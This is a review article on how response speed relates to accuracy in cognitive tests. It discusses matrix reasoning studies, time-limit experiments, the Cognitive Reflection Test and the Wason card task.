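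Slow answers can be less accurate than fast ones even when the extra time helps, because people switch strategies. Suppose someone first tries to recall the answer to each of 100 multiple-choice questions. They recall an answer to 70 of them after 20 seconds, and 90% of those answers are right. They spend another 30 seconds on each of the other 30, working from partial knowledge, and get half of them right. The slow answers are 40 percentage points less accurate than the fast ones. But if the person had to stop at 20 seconds and guess on those 30 questions, with four options each, their overall accuracy would drop from 78% to about 71%. If some people also guess before reading the question properly, accuracy plotted against response time forms an inverted U. Bolsinova and Molenaar describe a similar mixture of fast guesses, a fast reliable method and a slow error-prone one.

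Some direct evidence suggests that fast and slow errors have different causes. De Boeck and Jeon discuss multiplication problems that Coomans and colleagues studied. For 2 × 80, the wrong answer 40 was more common among fast errors, and 600 was more common among slow ones. Dividing instead of multiplying gives 40, but 600 has no such obvious source. De Boeck and Jeon interpret the fast errors as slips and the slow ones as complicated wrong operations or late guesses. They know of no other attempt to compare fast and slow errors in this way, so the result is only preliminary evidence of a general difference.

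If tiredness is the cause, the person gets less out of each additional minute. In the drift-diffusion model, this means the drift rate falls during the problem, so later evidence is weaker. The remedy might then be a rest rather than a tighter time limit.

De Boeck and Jeon offer another explanation, based on the burden of time and effort. At first, the growing chance of finding the answer makes up for the burden of continuing. Later the burden increases, and the person may come to think success less likely, until continuing no longer seems worthwhile. They expect this especially when the whole test has a time limit, because time spent on one item then leaves less for the others. This resembles the falling bounds in models of quick choices.

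Slow answers can also be less accurate when nothing changes while the person works on the problem. The student who skipped a chapter, for example, may be both slow and wrong on questions about it. The hierarchical model doesn't explain either result, because it gives each item the same difficulty for everyone. Gaps in knowledge are an especially plausible cause in knowledge tests, where one missing fact can make an otherwise easy question impossible.

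Several of these explanations fit the earlier peak in knowledge tests. People who can recall a fact usually do so quickly, so even a moderate delay may mean they have failed to recall it. In a reasoning test, a person who is slower than expected may still be working through the steps correctly. De Boeck and Jeon also say the peak comes earlier when a test depends more on knowledge and less on reasoning. However, this comparison uses only three tests of one kind and two of the other, and their content also differed.

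### How general the pattern is

In *Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off?*, Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022) used 29 data sets from cognitive tasks to test whether people were more accurate when they spent a little longer than usual, without any experimenter changing the time pressure. The results were inconsistent. In many cases, a little more time did not predict higher accuracy, and the relation could depend on the difficulty of the item.

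An earlier version of the study, *Speed accuracy tradeoff?* (Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues, 2020), helps explain this. It reports that among rapid responses, slower ones were typically more accurate. The relation between speed and accuracy also varied substantially from item to item, as it did in the Dutch arithmetic test.

These findings are consistent with Chen and colleagues' result but limit how far it can be generalized. On an inverted U, accuracy rises with time until the peak and then falls. If the peak comes early in one test and late in another, the average slopes will differ even if every test has the same general shape. The rising side of such a curve would also produce the improvement among rapid responses. But inconsistent slopes don't show that accuracy falls at long times in all 29 data sets, because some of the curves may level off, as on the first item of the arithmetic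 test. The evidence that very fast answers are less accurate is therefore broader than the evidence that very slow ones are.

Domingue and colleagues also found that response time is usually a weak predictor of accuracy. The curve can still be real, as the invented item in the table shows. Someone guessing from response time alone whether each answer to that item was right would do best to guess "right" whenever *z* was between about −2.4 and 2.4. Knowing the time would change the guess for fewer than 2% of answers. Most slowish answers would be correct, so a teacher would have little reason to suspect an answer just because it was slowish.

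They also found that people whose speed varies more tend to have lower ability, possibly because some of them are guessing or losing concentration, which is a particular problem in tests that don't count for anything. This pattern could also produce a false inverted U, whatever its cause. Suppose half the test-takers work steadily and get 80% of answers right, the other half vary twice as much in speed and get 60% right, and time makes no difference to accuracy within either group. The variable group will give most of the very fast and very slow answers, so those answers will be less accurate on average.

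With typical variations of 0.3 and 0.6 in log time, pooled accuracy is 73% at the expected time. It drops to 66% for answers that take 45% less or 82% more time than expected, and to 61% for answers even further from the expected time in either direction. Double-centring doesn't prevent this by itself, because it equalises people's average times but not how much their times vary, so an analysis also has to account for ability when predicting accuracy. Bolsinova and Molenaar's model does this and still found an inverted U for the typical item, so this pooling effect can't easily explain their result.

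### The same test with and without time limits

These analyses don't show what would happen if people had to work faster. The clearest evidence from a single test comes from the 2017 experiment by De Boeck and colleagues. A time limit on each item lowered accuracy, although faster answers were more accurate both with and without the limits. Domingue and colleagues also found that time limits consistently reduced accuracy in their data. Hurrying people therefore tends to make them less accurate, even where their fastest answers are the most accurate.

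Van der Linden's account of speed and ability helps reconcile the two results. He proposes that each person has a curve for the best performance they can manage at each speed, which falls as speed increases. A time limit pushes people along this curve, so they become faster and less accurate. But a person whose motivation drops can perform below the curve, and may then be both slower and less accurate than they could be.

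A time limit can lower accuracy even when faster answers are more often correct, as an invented example shows. Suppose that without a limit, a person takes 30 seconds and is 85% correct when concentrating well, and takes 50 seconds and is 60% correct when concentrating badly. A limit cuts these times to 25 and 35 seconds, and accuracy to 80% and 50%. If the two states are equally common, overall accuracy falls from 72.5% to 65%. With or without the limit, the faster answers are more accurate because they come from periods of good concentration.

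De Boeck and colleagues' result doesn't rule out an inverted U on their test. They report a single direction for the relation between time and accuracy, but accuracy can still drop among the very fastest answers, as it did on the arithmetic items.

De Boeck and colleagues also found that changes in people's effective speed and ability could not fully account for the effect of the time limits. This complicates van der Linden's account, because a limit that only moved people along their curves would leave the properties of the items unchanged. The test worked somewhat differently under the two conditions, so a person's score with a limit isn't simply their untimed score minus a fixed amount.

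## Easy and hard items in matrix puzzles

The relation between time and accuracy varied from item to item in the Dutch arithmetic test and in the 29 data sets that Domingue and colleagues compared. Matrix puzzles are useful for finding out why, because a test designer can make them harder by adding rules while keeping the format the same.

A matrix item is a grid of nine cells, eight of which contain geometric figures that follow rules. The person has to work out what belongs in the empty ninth cell. *Sometimes More Is Better, and Sometimes Less Is Better* (Becker, Schmitz and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which an arrow turns 90 degrees anticlockwise from each cell to the next along a row, and the circles in the first two cells of a row add up to the circles in the third. Someone who finds only the arrow rule can get the arrow right and the circles wrong.

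The best-known tests of this kind are Raven's matrices. The advanced version has 36 items of increasing difficulty, each with eight answer options. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* (Gonthier, 2023) describes Raven's matrices as the test most representative of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. The items need almost no reading or school knowledge, so a wrong answer is more likely to reflect a failure of reasoning than a missing fact. In the most influential account of how people solve them, by Carpenter, Just and Shell, people compare the figures, infer the rules step by step and apply them to the empty cell. They need working memory to hold the rules they have found while they look for others, so items with more rules are usually harder.

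### From problem solving to matrices

The time-on-task effect is the correlation between the time spent on an item and the chance of answering it correctly. It is positive when slower answers are more often right. Becker and colleagues avoid the term because "effect" suggests that time causes the difference in accuracy, when the studies only measure a correlation.

In *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving* (2014), Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues studied 1,020 German adults in the trial run of an international survey of adult skills. The participants had no overall time limit. In one reading task, they searched a list of preschool rules for the latest time children should arrive. In one problem-solving task, they looked through simulated job-search sites and bookmarked those that required neither registration nor a fee. Slower answers were more often right in problem solving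 and less often right in reading.

Goldhammer and colleagues had predicted both results from the difference between automatic and controlled processing, which is much the same as that between intuitive and deliberate thinking. A slow answer suggests a lack of skill if practice has made the task automatic, but suggests that the person went through all the steps if the task needs controlled processing. The results within each kind of task also fitted this idea. The effect was most positive on the hardest problem-solving tasks and most negative on the easiest reading tasks, and it was less positive, or more negative, for more skilled people.

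Matrix items should then behave like problem solving, since people have to infer the rules. Goldhammer, Naumann and Greiff (2015), in *More is not Always Better*, tested this prediction on 230 German high school and university students, who took the 36 Raven's items without a time limit. The average effect turned out to be negative. Their model amounts to

log(odds correct) = 1.74 + ability + easiness + slope × *x*

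where *x* is the logarithm of the response time minus its average. Ability and easiness are zero for the average person and the average item. The slope is the time-on-task effect, which averaged −0.65 but varied between people and between items.

They report the figures for an able student on an easy item and for a less able student on a hard one. The able student has an ability of 1.54, the easy item has an easiness of 1.38, and the slope for this pair is −1.23. At the average response time, the log odds are 1.74 + 1.54 + 1.38 = 4.66, which is a 99.1% chance of success. The less able student has an ability of −1.57, the hard item has an easiness of −1.27, and the slope is +0.20. The log odds are then −1.10, which is a 25.0% chance. The same calculation for shorter and longer times gives these predictions:

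| Person and item | Slope | *x* = −1 | *x* = 0 | *x* = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Able student, easy item | −1.23 | 99.7% | 99.1% | 96.9% |
| Average student, average item | −0.65 | 92% | 85% | 75% |
| Less able student, hard item | +0.20 | 21% | 25% | 29% |

A one-unit increase in *x* means the response takes about 2.7 times as long if the logarithms are natural, or ten times as long if they are base ten. The paper doesn't specify which. Either way, the steepest slope produces the smallest change in accuracy, because the able student is almost certain to solve the easy item at any speed.

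Like other straight-line models, this one can't detect an inverted U. It also uses raw rather than residual response times, so the average slope partly reflects differences between people and between items.

Slopes also rose with the number of rules in an item, which Carpenter, Just and Shell had already counted for 25 of the items. The average slope was −1.18 for items with one rule, −0.87 for two, −0.56 for three, −0.25 for four and +0.06 for five. Neubauer had found a similar pattern in 1990 by correlating people's average response times on Raven's items with their total scores. The correlation was negative for easy items, about zero for medium ones and positive for hard ones, although Becker and colleagues note that only the negative correlation differed reliably from zero.

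Few of the Raven's items were hard for the students in the 2015 study, who got 74% right on average. Becker and colleagues therefore gave harder items to a more varied group, 478 members of a German online panel who were 41 years old on average. The share of participants who solved an item ranged from 10% to 96% across the 38 items and averaged 39%. Participants built the missing figure by clicking on symbols instead of choosing it from a set of options.

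The average slope was −0.31, which wasn't reliably different from zero, but slopes differed greatly between items and between people. On items with one rule, slower answers were less accurate for everyone. On items with two or three rules, slower answers were less accurate for more able people but more accurate for less able people. On items with four rules, slower answers were more accurate for both groups.

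The direction of this change is clearer than its size. The model's coefficient implies that each added rule raises the slope by 1.00, but the slopes Becker and colleagues report for one to four rules rise by only about 0.2 per rule. They also limited each item to 90 seconds and discarded the 6% of answers that reached the limit. Most of these were probably unfinished, and many were presumably on hard items, so leaving them out may have made slow answers to hard items look better than they were.

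### Ten subsamples of medical school applicants

Krämer, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Replicability and Generalizability of the Time on Task Effect*, checked whether the pattern would recur in new samples and on other tests. They studied applicants to German medical schools who took four practice tests online in 2021, unsupervised and without time limits. Three tested reasoning, one each with matrices, arithmetic word problems and verbal puzzles, and the fourth tested knowledge of the natural sciences. In the matrix test, people again built their own answers. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of ten sets of 28 matrices. Six matrices appeared in every set. The ten resulting groups served as repetitions of the same study.

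Of the 4,527 people who completed all four tests, Krämer and colleagues kept 2,640. They removed 1,603 people who, on at least one test, averaged less than six seconds per item and got nothing right. They removed another 153 for short times alone, 76 for having no correct answers, 45 for extremely long average times and ten for being over 40 years old. From the remaining data, they dropped individual answers that took less than 5 seconds or at least 250 seconds. Many of the people they removed had probably clicked through the tests to see what the admission test would be like.

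These exclusions take away most of the left side of any inverted U. With all 4,527 people in the data, the fastest answers would have been very inaccurate, because so many were rapid guesses, given too quickly for the person to have read the item and worked on it. The published slopes describe what happens among people who mostly tried:

| Test | Correct | Average slope | Slope and ability (correlation) | Slope and easiness (correlation) |
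|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Matrices | 64% | −0.60 | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Arithmetic problems | 53% | −0.23 | −0.50 | −0.77 |
| Verbal reasoning | 63% | +0.34 | −0.21 | 0.05 |
| Science knowledge | 49% | −0.08 | −0.60 | 0.03 |

In the matrix test, all ten subsamples had negative slopes, ranging from −1.21 to −0.22, and the slopes differed no more than chance could explain. A slope of −0.60 means each extra unit of log time multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.55. A person with a 64% chance of success at one response time would have a 49% chance at a response time one log unit longer.

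The effect reversed for less able people on hard matrices, where their slower answers were more accurate, as in the earlier studies. In all four tests, more able people had more negative slopes. This correlation could be partly an artefact in the matrix test, because ability and slope were both calculated from the same answers. When Krämer and colleagues measured ability by the other three tests instead, its correlation with the matrix slopes was weaker but still negative (−0.22).

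A person's slope was not a stable trait. Slopes from the two halves of the items correlated at 0.41 for the matrices and only 0.04 for verbal reasoning. Correlations between different tests ranged from 0.08 to 0.22. A teacher therefore couldn't use one of these tests to sort pupils into those who do better when they answer quickly and those who do better when they answer slowly.

Krämer and colleagues also added a curve to their model of the matrix data. It improved the fit but explained hardly any more of the variation in accuracy. They used the same curvature for every person and item, so they could have missed the kind of differences between items seen in the Dutch arithmetic test. Still, the matrix data provide little evidence of an inverted U among people who tried.

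### Three explanations for the change of direction

One explanation is the difference between automatic and controlled processing. Becker and colleagues extend it with the idea of cognitive load, which they define as the item's demands relative to the person's capacity. When an item is within their capacity, people can take in the whole pattern at once, and a slow answer suggests a lapse of attention or a misunderstanding. When it exceeds their capacity, they have to work on one rule at a time, and taking more time helps. Goldhammer and colleagues suggested in 2015 that failing attempts also last longer because people notice an inconsistency. Someone who has inferred the wrong rules may find that none of the eight options fits, and keep searching.

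| Explanation | Slower answers should be more accurate when | Slower answers should be less accurate when |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic or controlled processing | the task needs step-by-step work | practice has made the task automatic |
| Cognitive load | the item exceeds the person's capacity | the item is within the person's capacity |
| Inconsistency | few people notice their errors | people notice that an answer doesn't fit and keep trying |

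The negative average slope on Raven's matrices is evidence against the simplest version of the first explanation, in which all reasoning tasks count as controlled. Goldhammer and colleagues considered whether the items were too easy for their students, but they also cite Hornke's work on adaptive matrix tests, which match difficulty to each person so that about half the answers are right. Wrong answers still took longer than correct ones on these tests. This result is also hard to reconcile with the cognitive load explanation, since an item a person has an even chance of solving should be near the limit of that person's capacity.

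Cognitive load explains why, in Becker and colleagues' data, the relationship changed direction on easier items for less able people than for able people. It explains differences between tests less well. Krämer and colleagues' applicants found the matrices and the verbal puzzles about equally hard and spent about 55 seconds per item on both, but the slope was −0.60 for the matrices and +0.34 for the verbal puzzles. Harder items also didn't have more positive slopes within the verbal test or the science test. Krämer and colleagues point out that a science question can be hard because few people have learned the answer, even if it takes little processing. That explanation doesn't apply to the verbal puzzles, although estimates for individual items are unreliable in a test with only 16 of them.

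Goldhammer and colleagues tested the idea about inconsistency by looking at the kinds of errors people made. An incomplete answer, such as one with the right arrow and the wrong circles, can look correct to the person who chose it. An answer based on a wrong principle is more likely to clash with the options. If noticing a clash prolongs failing attempts, slopes should be less negative on items where more of the errors are incomplete answers. An exploratory analysis of 20 items fit this prediction, as an item with 20 percentage points more incomplete answers among its errors had a slope about 0.23 higher. Once the model included the kinds of errors, the number of rules no longer reliably influenced the slope.

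The answer options can't be the main cause of the clash. If they were, the negative effect should weaken when people build their own answers, but in Krämer and colleagues' study, where people did this, the slope of −0.60 was almost the same as the −0.65 for multiple-choice items. The average slope was close to zero in Becker and colleagues' study, where people also built their own answers, but they caution that harder items and more varied participants could explain the difference from the 2015 study. People might notice a clash without answer options, for example when a rule that works in the first row fails in the second.

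### Where people spend the most time

Response time plotted against difficulty can also form an inverted U, which is easy to confuse with the curve of accuracy against response time. Lyu and Bolt (2024), in *A Psychometric Perspective on the Associations between Response Accuracy and Response Time*, analysed a 75-item mathematics test that 5,929 people took for college placement in the American Midwest. They estimated each person's ability and each item's difficulty, and used the gap between them to calculate the person's chance of success. Compared with the average time for the item, people took longest when their chance of success was near one half, and were quicker when they were likely to be either right or wrong.

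Lyu and Bolt suggest that people who know the answer give it quickly, people who clearly don't know it move on, and those in between keep working because they might succeed. Gonçalves's model similarly predicts that people spend the most time on problems of middling difficulty. Gonthier found a similar pattern in students who took Raven's matrices without a time limit. Their response times rose as the items became harder, then dropped on the last few, apparently because some students gave up.

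This curve could explain why the time-on-task effect changes direction, but it doesn't mean that medium-speed answers are the most accurate. Suppose people spend 60 seconds on an item when their chance of success is 50%, and one second less for each percentage point above or below that.

| Invented case | Chance of success | Response time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easy item, stronger person | 95% | 15 s |
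| Easy item, weaker person | 60% | 50 s |
| Hard item, stronger person | 40% | 50 s |
| Hard item, weaker person | 5% | 15 s |

The slower person is less accurate on the easy item and more accurate on the hard one, as in the matrix studies. But in this example, each person's chance of success determines how long they work, and taking longer doesn't change that chance.

A person's chance of solving an item depends on general ability and on gaps in knowledge, such as those of a student who skipped a chapter. Lyu and Bolt simulated 10,000 people answering 200 items to see what effects such gaps could have. Each simulated person had a general ability and separate knowledge for each item, and response time was longest when the chance of success was one half.

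In the simulation, slower answers were less accurate on easy items, and this relation became more positive as the items got harder. It was more negative for more able people. When Lyu and Bolt plotted accuracy against residual response time, taking ability and difficulty into account, they got an inverted U, with accuracy peaking at a response time slightly shorter than expected and then falling. A real inverted U of this kind could therefore appear in a data set even if thinking longer never did any harm.

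Lyu and Bolt built the rule about response time into the simulation, so the simulation shows only that the rule is enough to produce these patterns. They acknowledge that such data can't establish whether time affects accuracy or the chance of success affects time, and that both may happen. For the real test data, they subtracted each item's average time but not each person's, so differences in people's general speed may have influenced the curve.

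Their simulation also weakens some of the evidence for separate fast and slow processes. *Distinguishing Fast and Slow Processes in Accuracy* (Coomans, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) used data from a website where children practise arithmetic, and counted an answer as fast if it came within half the time allowed. Among the 18,744 children who answered both 100 × 3000 and 80 × 2, fast answers to 80 × 2 were right 81% of the time and slow answers 68% of the time. A model with separate difficulties for fast and slow answers to each problem fitted almost perfectly, with a misfit score of 0.2. A model with a single difficulty for each problem scored 365, where anything above about 21 indicates a poor fit.

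However, in Lyu and Bolt's simulation, item difficulty also seemed to differ between fast and slow answers, even though all the answers came from the same process. The children's wrong answers are better evidence for two processes, because the simulation doesn't explain why fast and slow errors would differ in kind.

### Raven's matrices under time pressure

In the main experiment, Gonthier randomly assigned French undergraduates to take 18 of the Raven's items with no time limit, a 20-minute limit or a 10-minute limit, and analysed the results of 295 of them. Students with a limit saw a countdown clock while they worked. Because the limits were assigned at random, the experiment can test whether the time available affects performance, rather than only whether it predicts performance.

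Students without a time limit took 12 minutes on average to finish these items, and almost all of them finished within 20. Students with a 20-minute limit took only 10 minutes on average, and those with a 10-minute limit took 8. They began to hurry on the first item, and most finished with time to spare.

Accuracy was 0.35 standard deviations lower with the 20-minute limit than with no limit, and 0.59 lower with the 10-minute limit. Students reached all but 0.2% of the items under the 20-minute limit and all but 2.2% under the 10-minute limit, so nearly all of the loss came from items they had answered rather than from running out of time.

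Time limits reduced accuracy by about the same amount throughout the test, with no reliable difference between early items and the later, harder ones, even though they cut response times most on the harder items. If the slopes in the matrix studies measured the benefit of extra time, hurrying should have improved accuracy on easy items and reduced it most on hard ones. A negative slope on an easy item is therefore a poor reason to tell people to answer it faster.

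The relation between time and accuracy was weaker than the earlier studies suggest. Among the 97 students without a time limit, slower answers were not reliably more or less accurate, and this didn't change as the items got harder. The clearest evidence of a relation came from the group with a 20-minute limit, whose slower answers were less accurate on average, though the difference was smaller on harder items. The groups were small and took only half the full test, so the experiment may have missed a modest effect in the group without a limit.

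Students under time pressure were also less accurate than the others when Gonthier compared answers that had taken equally long. Gonthier concludes that the pressure interfered with their thinking as well as making them faster. This is plausible, but random assignment doesn't guarantee it. A student who takes 40 seconds on an item under pressure might have taken 60 without it. The comparison matches that student with someone who took 40 seconds without pressure, and who may have found the item easier.

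The students' own reports give some support to Gonthier's interpretation. Those with a limit were less confident in their answers. Those with only 10 minutes were also less likely to say they had worked out the missing figure before looking at the options, which is usually the more effective strategy. They didn't report checking the options one by one any more often, so Gonthier suspects they guessed more. Gonthier proposes reducing the harm from a limit by telling people that 20 minutes is enough for 95% of test-takers to finish at their own pace, but the experiment didn't test this.

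## Problems with a tempting wrong answer

Time limits lowered accuracy on matrices by about the same amount on easy and hard items. Haste should do more harm on problems that make most people think of the same wrong answer first. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the question is what the ball costs. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. In *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, only 28% of participants got this right, while 68% answered 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

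The problem comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three problems that Frederick introduced in 2005. Another asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The correct answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but the tempting answer is 100 minutes. The third asks when a patch of lily pads covered half a lake if it doubles in size every day and covered the whole lake after 48 days. The correct answer is 47 days, and the tempting one is 24. *Social preferences and cognitive reflection* quotes Frederick, who calls the problems easy in the sense that people readily understand the solution once someone explains it.

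The usual account of the test predicts that wrong answers will be faster than correct ones. The tempting answer comes to mind almost at once, and people who accept it without checking, a failure psychologists call "cognitive miserliness", answer quickly and wrongly. People who check it notice the mistake and take longer to work out the correct answer. If haste causes errors on any kind of reasoning problem, it should cause them on this kind.

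### Are the wrong answers faster?

*Thinking fast, thinking badly* (Jimenez, Rodriguez-Lara and colleagues, 2017) tested the prediction on 2,347 Danish adults, who took the test online at home. *Slower is not always better* (Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues, 2017) tested it on 391 British undergraduates who hadn't seen the problems before. Both studies separated the tempting answer from other wrong answers. The table gives the median time for each kind of answer, with its share of all answers in brackets.

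| Sample and problem | Correct | Tempting answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Danish adults, bat and ball | 71 s (36%) | 33 s (61%) | 63 s (3%) |
| Danish adults, widgets | 65 s (51%) | 46 s (33%) | 72 s (16%) |
| Danish adults, lily pads | 59 s (59%) | 42 s (32%) | 158 s (9%) |
| British students, bat and ball | 35 s (30%) | 19 s (66%) | 27 s (4%) |
| British students, widgets | 29 s (30%) | 24 s (53%) | 34 s (16%) |
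| British students, lily pads | 28 s (42%) | 25 s (46%) | 51 s (13%) |

The bat-and-ball problem fits the prediction well, since correct answers took about twice as long as the tempting one in both samples. On the other two problems, the Danes' correct answers were also clearly slower, but the British students' were only three to five seconds slower, a difference that could be due to chance. Stupple and colleagues had enough answers to detect a gap as large as the one on the bat-and-ball problem, so any real gap for the British students on the other two is probably much smaller.

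The Danes answered at home, which may explain part of the disagreement. Jimenez and colleagues point out that people at home could ask for help or look up the answer, which would add slow correct answers. They also tested 311 students in a laboratory in Seville. On the lily-pad problem, those students' correct answers were the fastest, with a median of 47 seconds, compared with 53 for the tempting answer and 86 for other wrong answers.

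Total time on the test barely predicted the number of correct answers. The two correlated at 0.18 among the British students, so time accounted for about 3% of the variation in scores. Among the Danes it accounted for about 1%. The three problems also seem to measure different things. Students who took longer on the bat-and-ball problem had higher total scores, but those who took longer on the lily-pad problem had lower ones. Stupple and colleagues suggest that the lily-pad problem needs hardly any calculation, because people only have to realise that the patch was half its final size the day before. Those who see this can answer quickly, while those who start calculating can take a long time and still get it wrong.

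### Changing what intuition suggests

Comparing people who got a problem right with people who got it wrong confuses differences in how they thought with differences in ability. Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and Hügelschäfer (2016), in *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times*, avoided this by giving the same 158 German students two versions of several problems, similar in length but different in what intuition suggests.

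One version of the bat-and-ball problem used a postcard and a pen. In the other, a magazine and a banana cost 290 cents together and the magazine costs 200, so splitting the total into 200 and 90 gives the right answer. One version of the widget problem removed the temptation without making the answer obvious: if 60 machines make 60 bricks in 100 minutes, how long do 100 machines need to make 100 bricks? In two further pairs, one version kept the tempting shortcut but changed the numbers so that it led to the right answer. In one of these pairs, a man buys a pig for 60 euros, sells it for 70, buys it back for 80 and sells it for 90. People who add up the successive price changes get 10 euros, but his profit is 20. In the pair's other version, he buys back a cow for 70 euros instead of 80, and both methods give 30.

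| Problem | Intuition | Median time | Correct |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Postcard and pen | misleading | 29.1 s | 58% |
| Magazine and banana | gives the answer directly | 17.3 s | 100% |
| Machines making tyres | misleading | 21.6 s | 72% |
| Machines making bricks | suggests nothing | 37.2 s | 78% |
| Pig trade | misleading | 33.7 s | 56% |
| Cow trade | right by a faulty method | 28.9 s | 73% |
| Share prices | misleading | 36.0 s | 82% |
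| Temperatures | right by a faulty method | 33.2 s | 94% |

People were fastest and most accurate when intuition pointed to the right answer, so speed goes with errors only when the first idea is wrong. On the machine problem, people took about 16 seconds longer without a tempting wrong answer, but their accuracy improved only slightly, and the gain could be due to chance. That comparison is weakened because 77% of the students said they had already seen at least one of the three original problems. Some of the quick correct answers about tyres may have come from memory, which couldn't help with the bricks.

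Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also compared different people's answers to the misleading problems, and the result contradicted the prediction. People who gave the tempting answer took about 18% longer than people who answered correctly, and those who gave other wrong answers took even longer. The researchers caution that people who make errors may be slower at these problems, so the comparison doesn't show that any one person's errors are slow.

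### A deadline and a delay

Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin (2024), in *Manipulating response times in the cognitive reflection test*, changed the time itself. They randomly assigned 598 people to answer without a time limit, within 30 seconds, or only after waiting 60 seconds. Everyone answered six problems, the original three and three less familiar ones. About 95% of those with a deadline met it, and the rest could still answer late. The researchers' regression estimates imply these shares of answers:

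| Condition | Correct | Tempting answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30-second deadline | 36% | 44% | 20% |
| No limit | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| 60-second delay | 49% | 39% | 12% |

People got more answers right with the delay than with the deadline, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that either condition differs from having no time limit is weaker. Both differences are clear in tests that treat all the answers as independent, but each person gave six answers, and both were borderline when Bilancini and colleagues counted correct answers per person.

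The deadline hardly changed the share of tempting answers, but it led people to give more of the other wrong answers. This is unexpected if hurried people fall back on intuition, because they should then give the tempting answer more often. Bilancini and colleagues suggest that people with 30 seconds to read and solve a problem may misread it or get confused. Thirty seconds is also enough for many people to reject 10 cents, but perhaps not to finish the algebra. The researchers also suggest that the tempting answers don't really measure intuition, since people who give them don't describe themselves as especially intuitive.

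The delay raised accuracy, as the usual account predicts, but only by about 6 percentage points. Half the answers were still wrong after at least a minute, so lack of time explains only a small part of the errors. In an exploratory analysis, the delay helped men but not women, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

A delay doesn't make people think about a problem. Stupple and colleagues describe experiments in which Thompson's team tried to slow people down by printing the problems so that they were hard to read. People took longer but generally weren't more accurate. In two of the experiments only the more able participants benefited, which suggests that extra time mainly helps people who know how to use it.

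### Right at once, or wrong after long thought

The usual account assumes that people reach the right answer by correcting a wrong intuition. To test this, researchers ask for two answers to each problem. People give the first under time pressure while doing a second demanding task, which leaves little capacity for deliberate thinking. They then see the problem again and answer without the time pressure or the second task.

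In *The Smart System 1*, Bago and De Neys (2019) used this method in seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem and concluded that the results cast doubt on the usual account. *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* explains that people seldom get such problems right in the end, but when they do, their first answer was often already right. In *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, De Neys argues that psychologists have wrongly assumed that only deliberation can produce the correct answer.

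These results concern the minority who solve the bat-and-ball problem. They don't mean that people should trust their first answer, which is usually wrong. People who solve the problem may spend part of a long response time checking or justifying an answer they already had, so the Danes' median of 71 seconds for a correct answer may be longer than the time they took to find it.

Research on belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, suggests the same. In *A diffusion model analysis of belief bias*, Schubert, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) review experiments in which less time didn't increase the bias, and one in which more time may have led people to rely more on their beliefs. In their own experiments, they fitted the drift-diffusion model to people's judgments of short arguments. When the task was to judge whether a conclusion was believable, regardless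 of logic, more intelligent people had more trouble if believability and logic conflicted. Schubert and colleagues infer that these people worked out the logic so quickly that it interfered with their judgments of believability. But when the task was to judge the logic, people who enjoy effortful thinking were better at setting their beliefs aside, which suggests that deliberation matters too.

People can also think for a long time and still give the tempting answer. Stupple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. Some people may feel that 10 cents is wrong but lack the algebra to find a better answer. Others may start a calculation, find it too demanding and return to their first idea. Others may use the time to look for arguments for the answer they already prefer. None of these people is avoiding effort, and more time might only let the last group find more arguments.

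The magazine-and-banana problem needs almost no thought, so the time spent on it is a rough baseline for how long it takes to read a problem and type an answer. The German students took a median of 17 seconds. The British students took 19 seconds to give the tempting answer, "10 cents", which left little time for thinking, so at least half of them plausibly didn't check their answer. But the Danes took 33 seconds, so many of them may have thought about the problem and still answered 10 cents.

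### Slow and fast answers to the card task

The Wason card task, a much harder problem with a tempting wrong answer, gives the prediction more support. People see four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and a rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. They are asked which cards they need to turn over to check the rule. Most pick D and 3, the cards the rule mentions. The correct choice is D and 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule, while nothing on the back of the 3 could.

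In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave versions of this task to several hundred people in Britain. Some rules were arbitrary, like the one about D and 3. Others were realistic, such as a parent's rule that children who are playing games must have finished their homework. Participants had to choose exactly two cards, so someone choosing at random would be right 17% of the time.

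People who took longer were more accurate. The researchers compared those who spent more than 80 seconds, about the slowest 15%, with everyone else. For a typical rule, their estimates imply the following accuracy:

| Participants | Arbitrary rule | Realistic rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| 80 seconds or less | 8% | 12% |
| More than 80 seconds | 16% | 38% |

The faster group did worse than chance because so many of them chose the two matching cards. The slower group did much better on realistic rules but only about as well as chance on arbitrary ones. Taking longer therefore wasn't enough by itself, and people seem to have needed a familiar situation to reason about. The slower participants may also have been more able or more motivated, since each person chose how long to spend. A 50 pence bonus for a correct answer made little difference.

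The same people also answered two other kinds of logical question, where response time mattered much less. In the first, they completed sentences such as "If seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are...", choosing between "smaller than seas" and "bigger than seas". Nearly everyone got these right, so slower answers had little room to be better. In the second, they judged whether a conclusion followed from two statements. For example, "some diamonds are transparent" is true, but it doesn't follow from "all diamonds are gems" and "some gems are transparent". People made many more mistakes on these, but response time still had no clear overall effect. Slower answers may have been better when logic and belief conflicted, which would fit the results of the card task, but the evidence was too weak to rely on.

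### Errors among the slowest answers

Most of these studies were poorly suited to finding a drop in accuracy at long response times. Lampinen and colleagues fitted curves that can only rise or only fall, and they stopped people at five minutes. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues removed unusually slow answers before comparing the versions of each problem. Bilancini and colleagues found that a one-minute wait did no harm on average, but their experiment can't show what happens after several minutes of continuous work.

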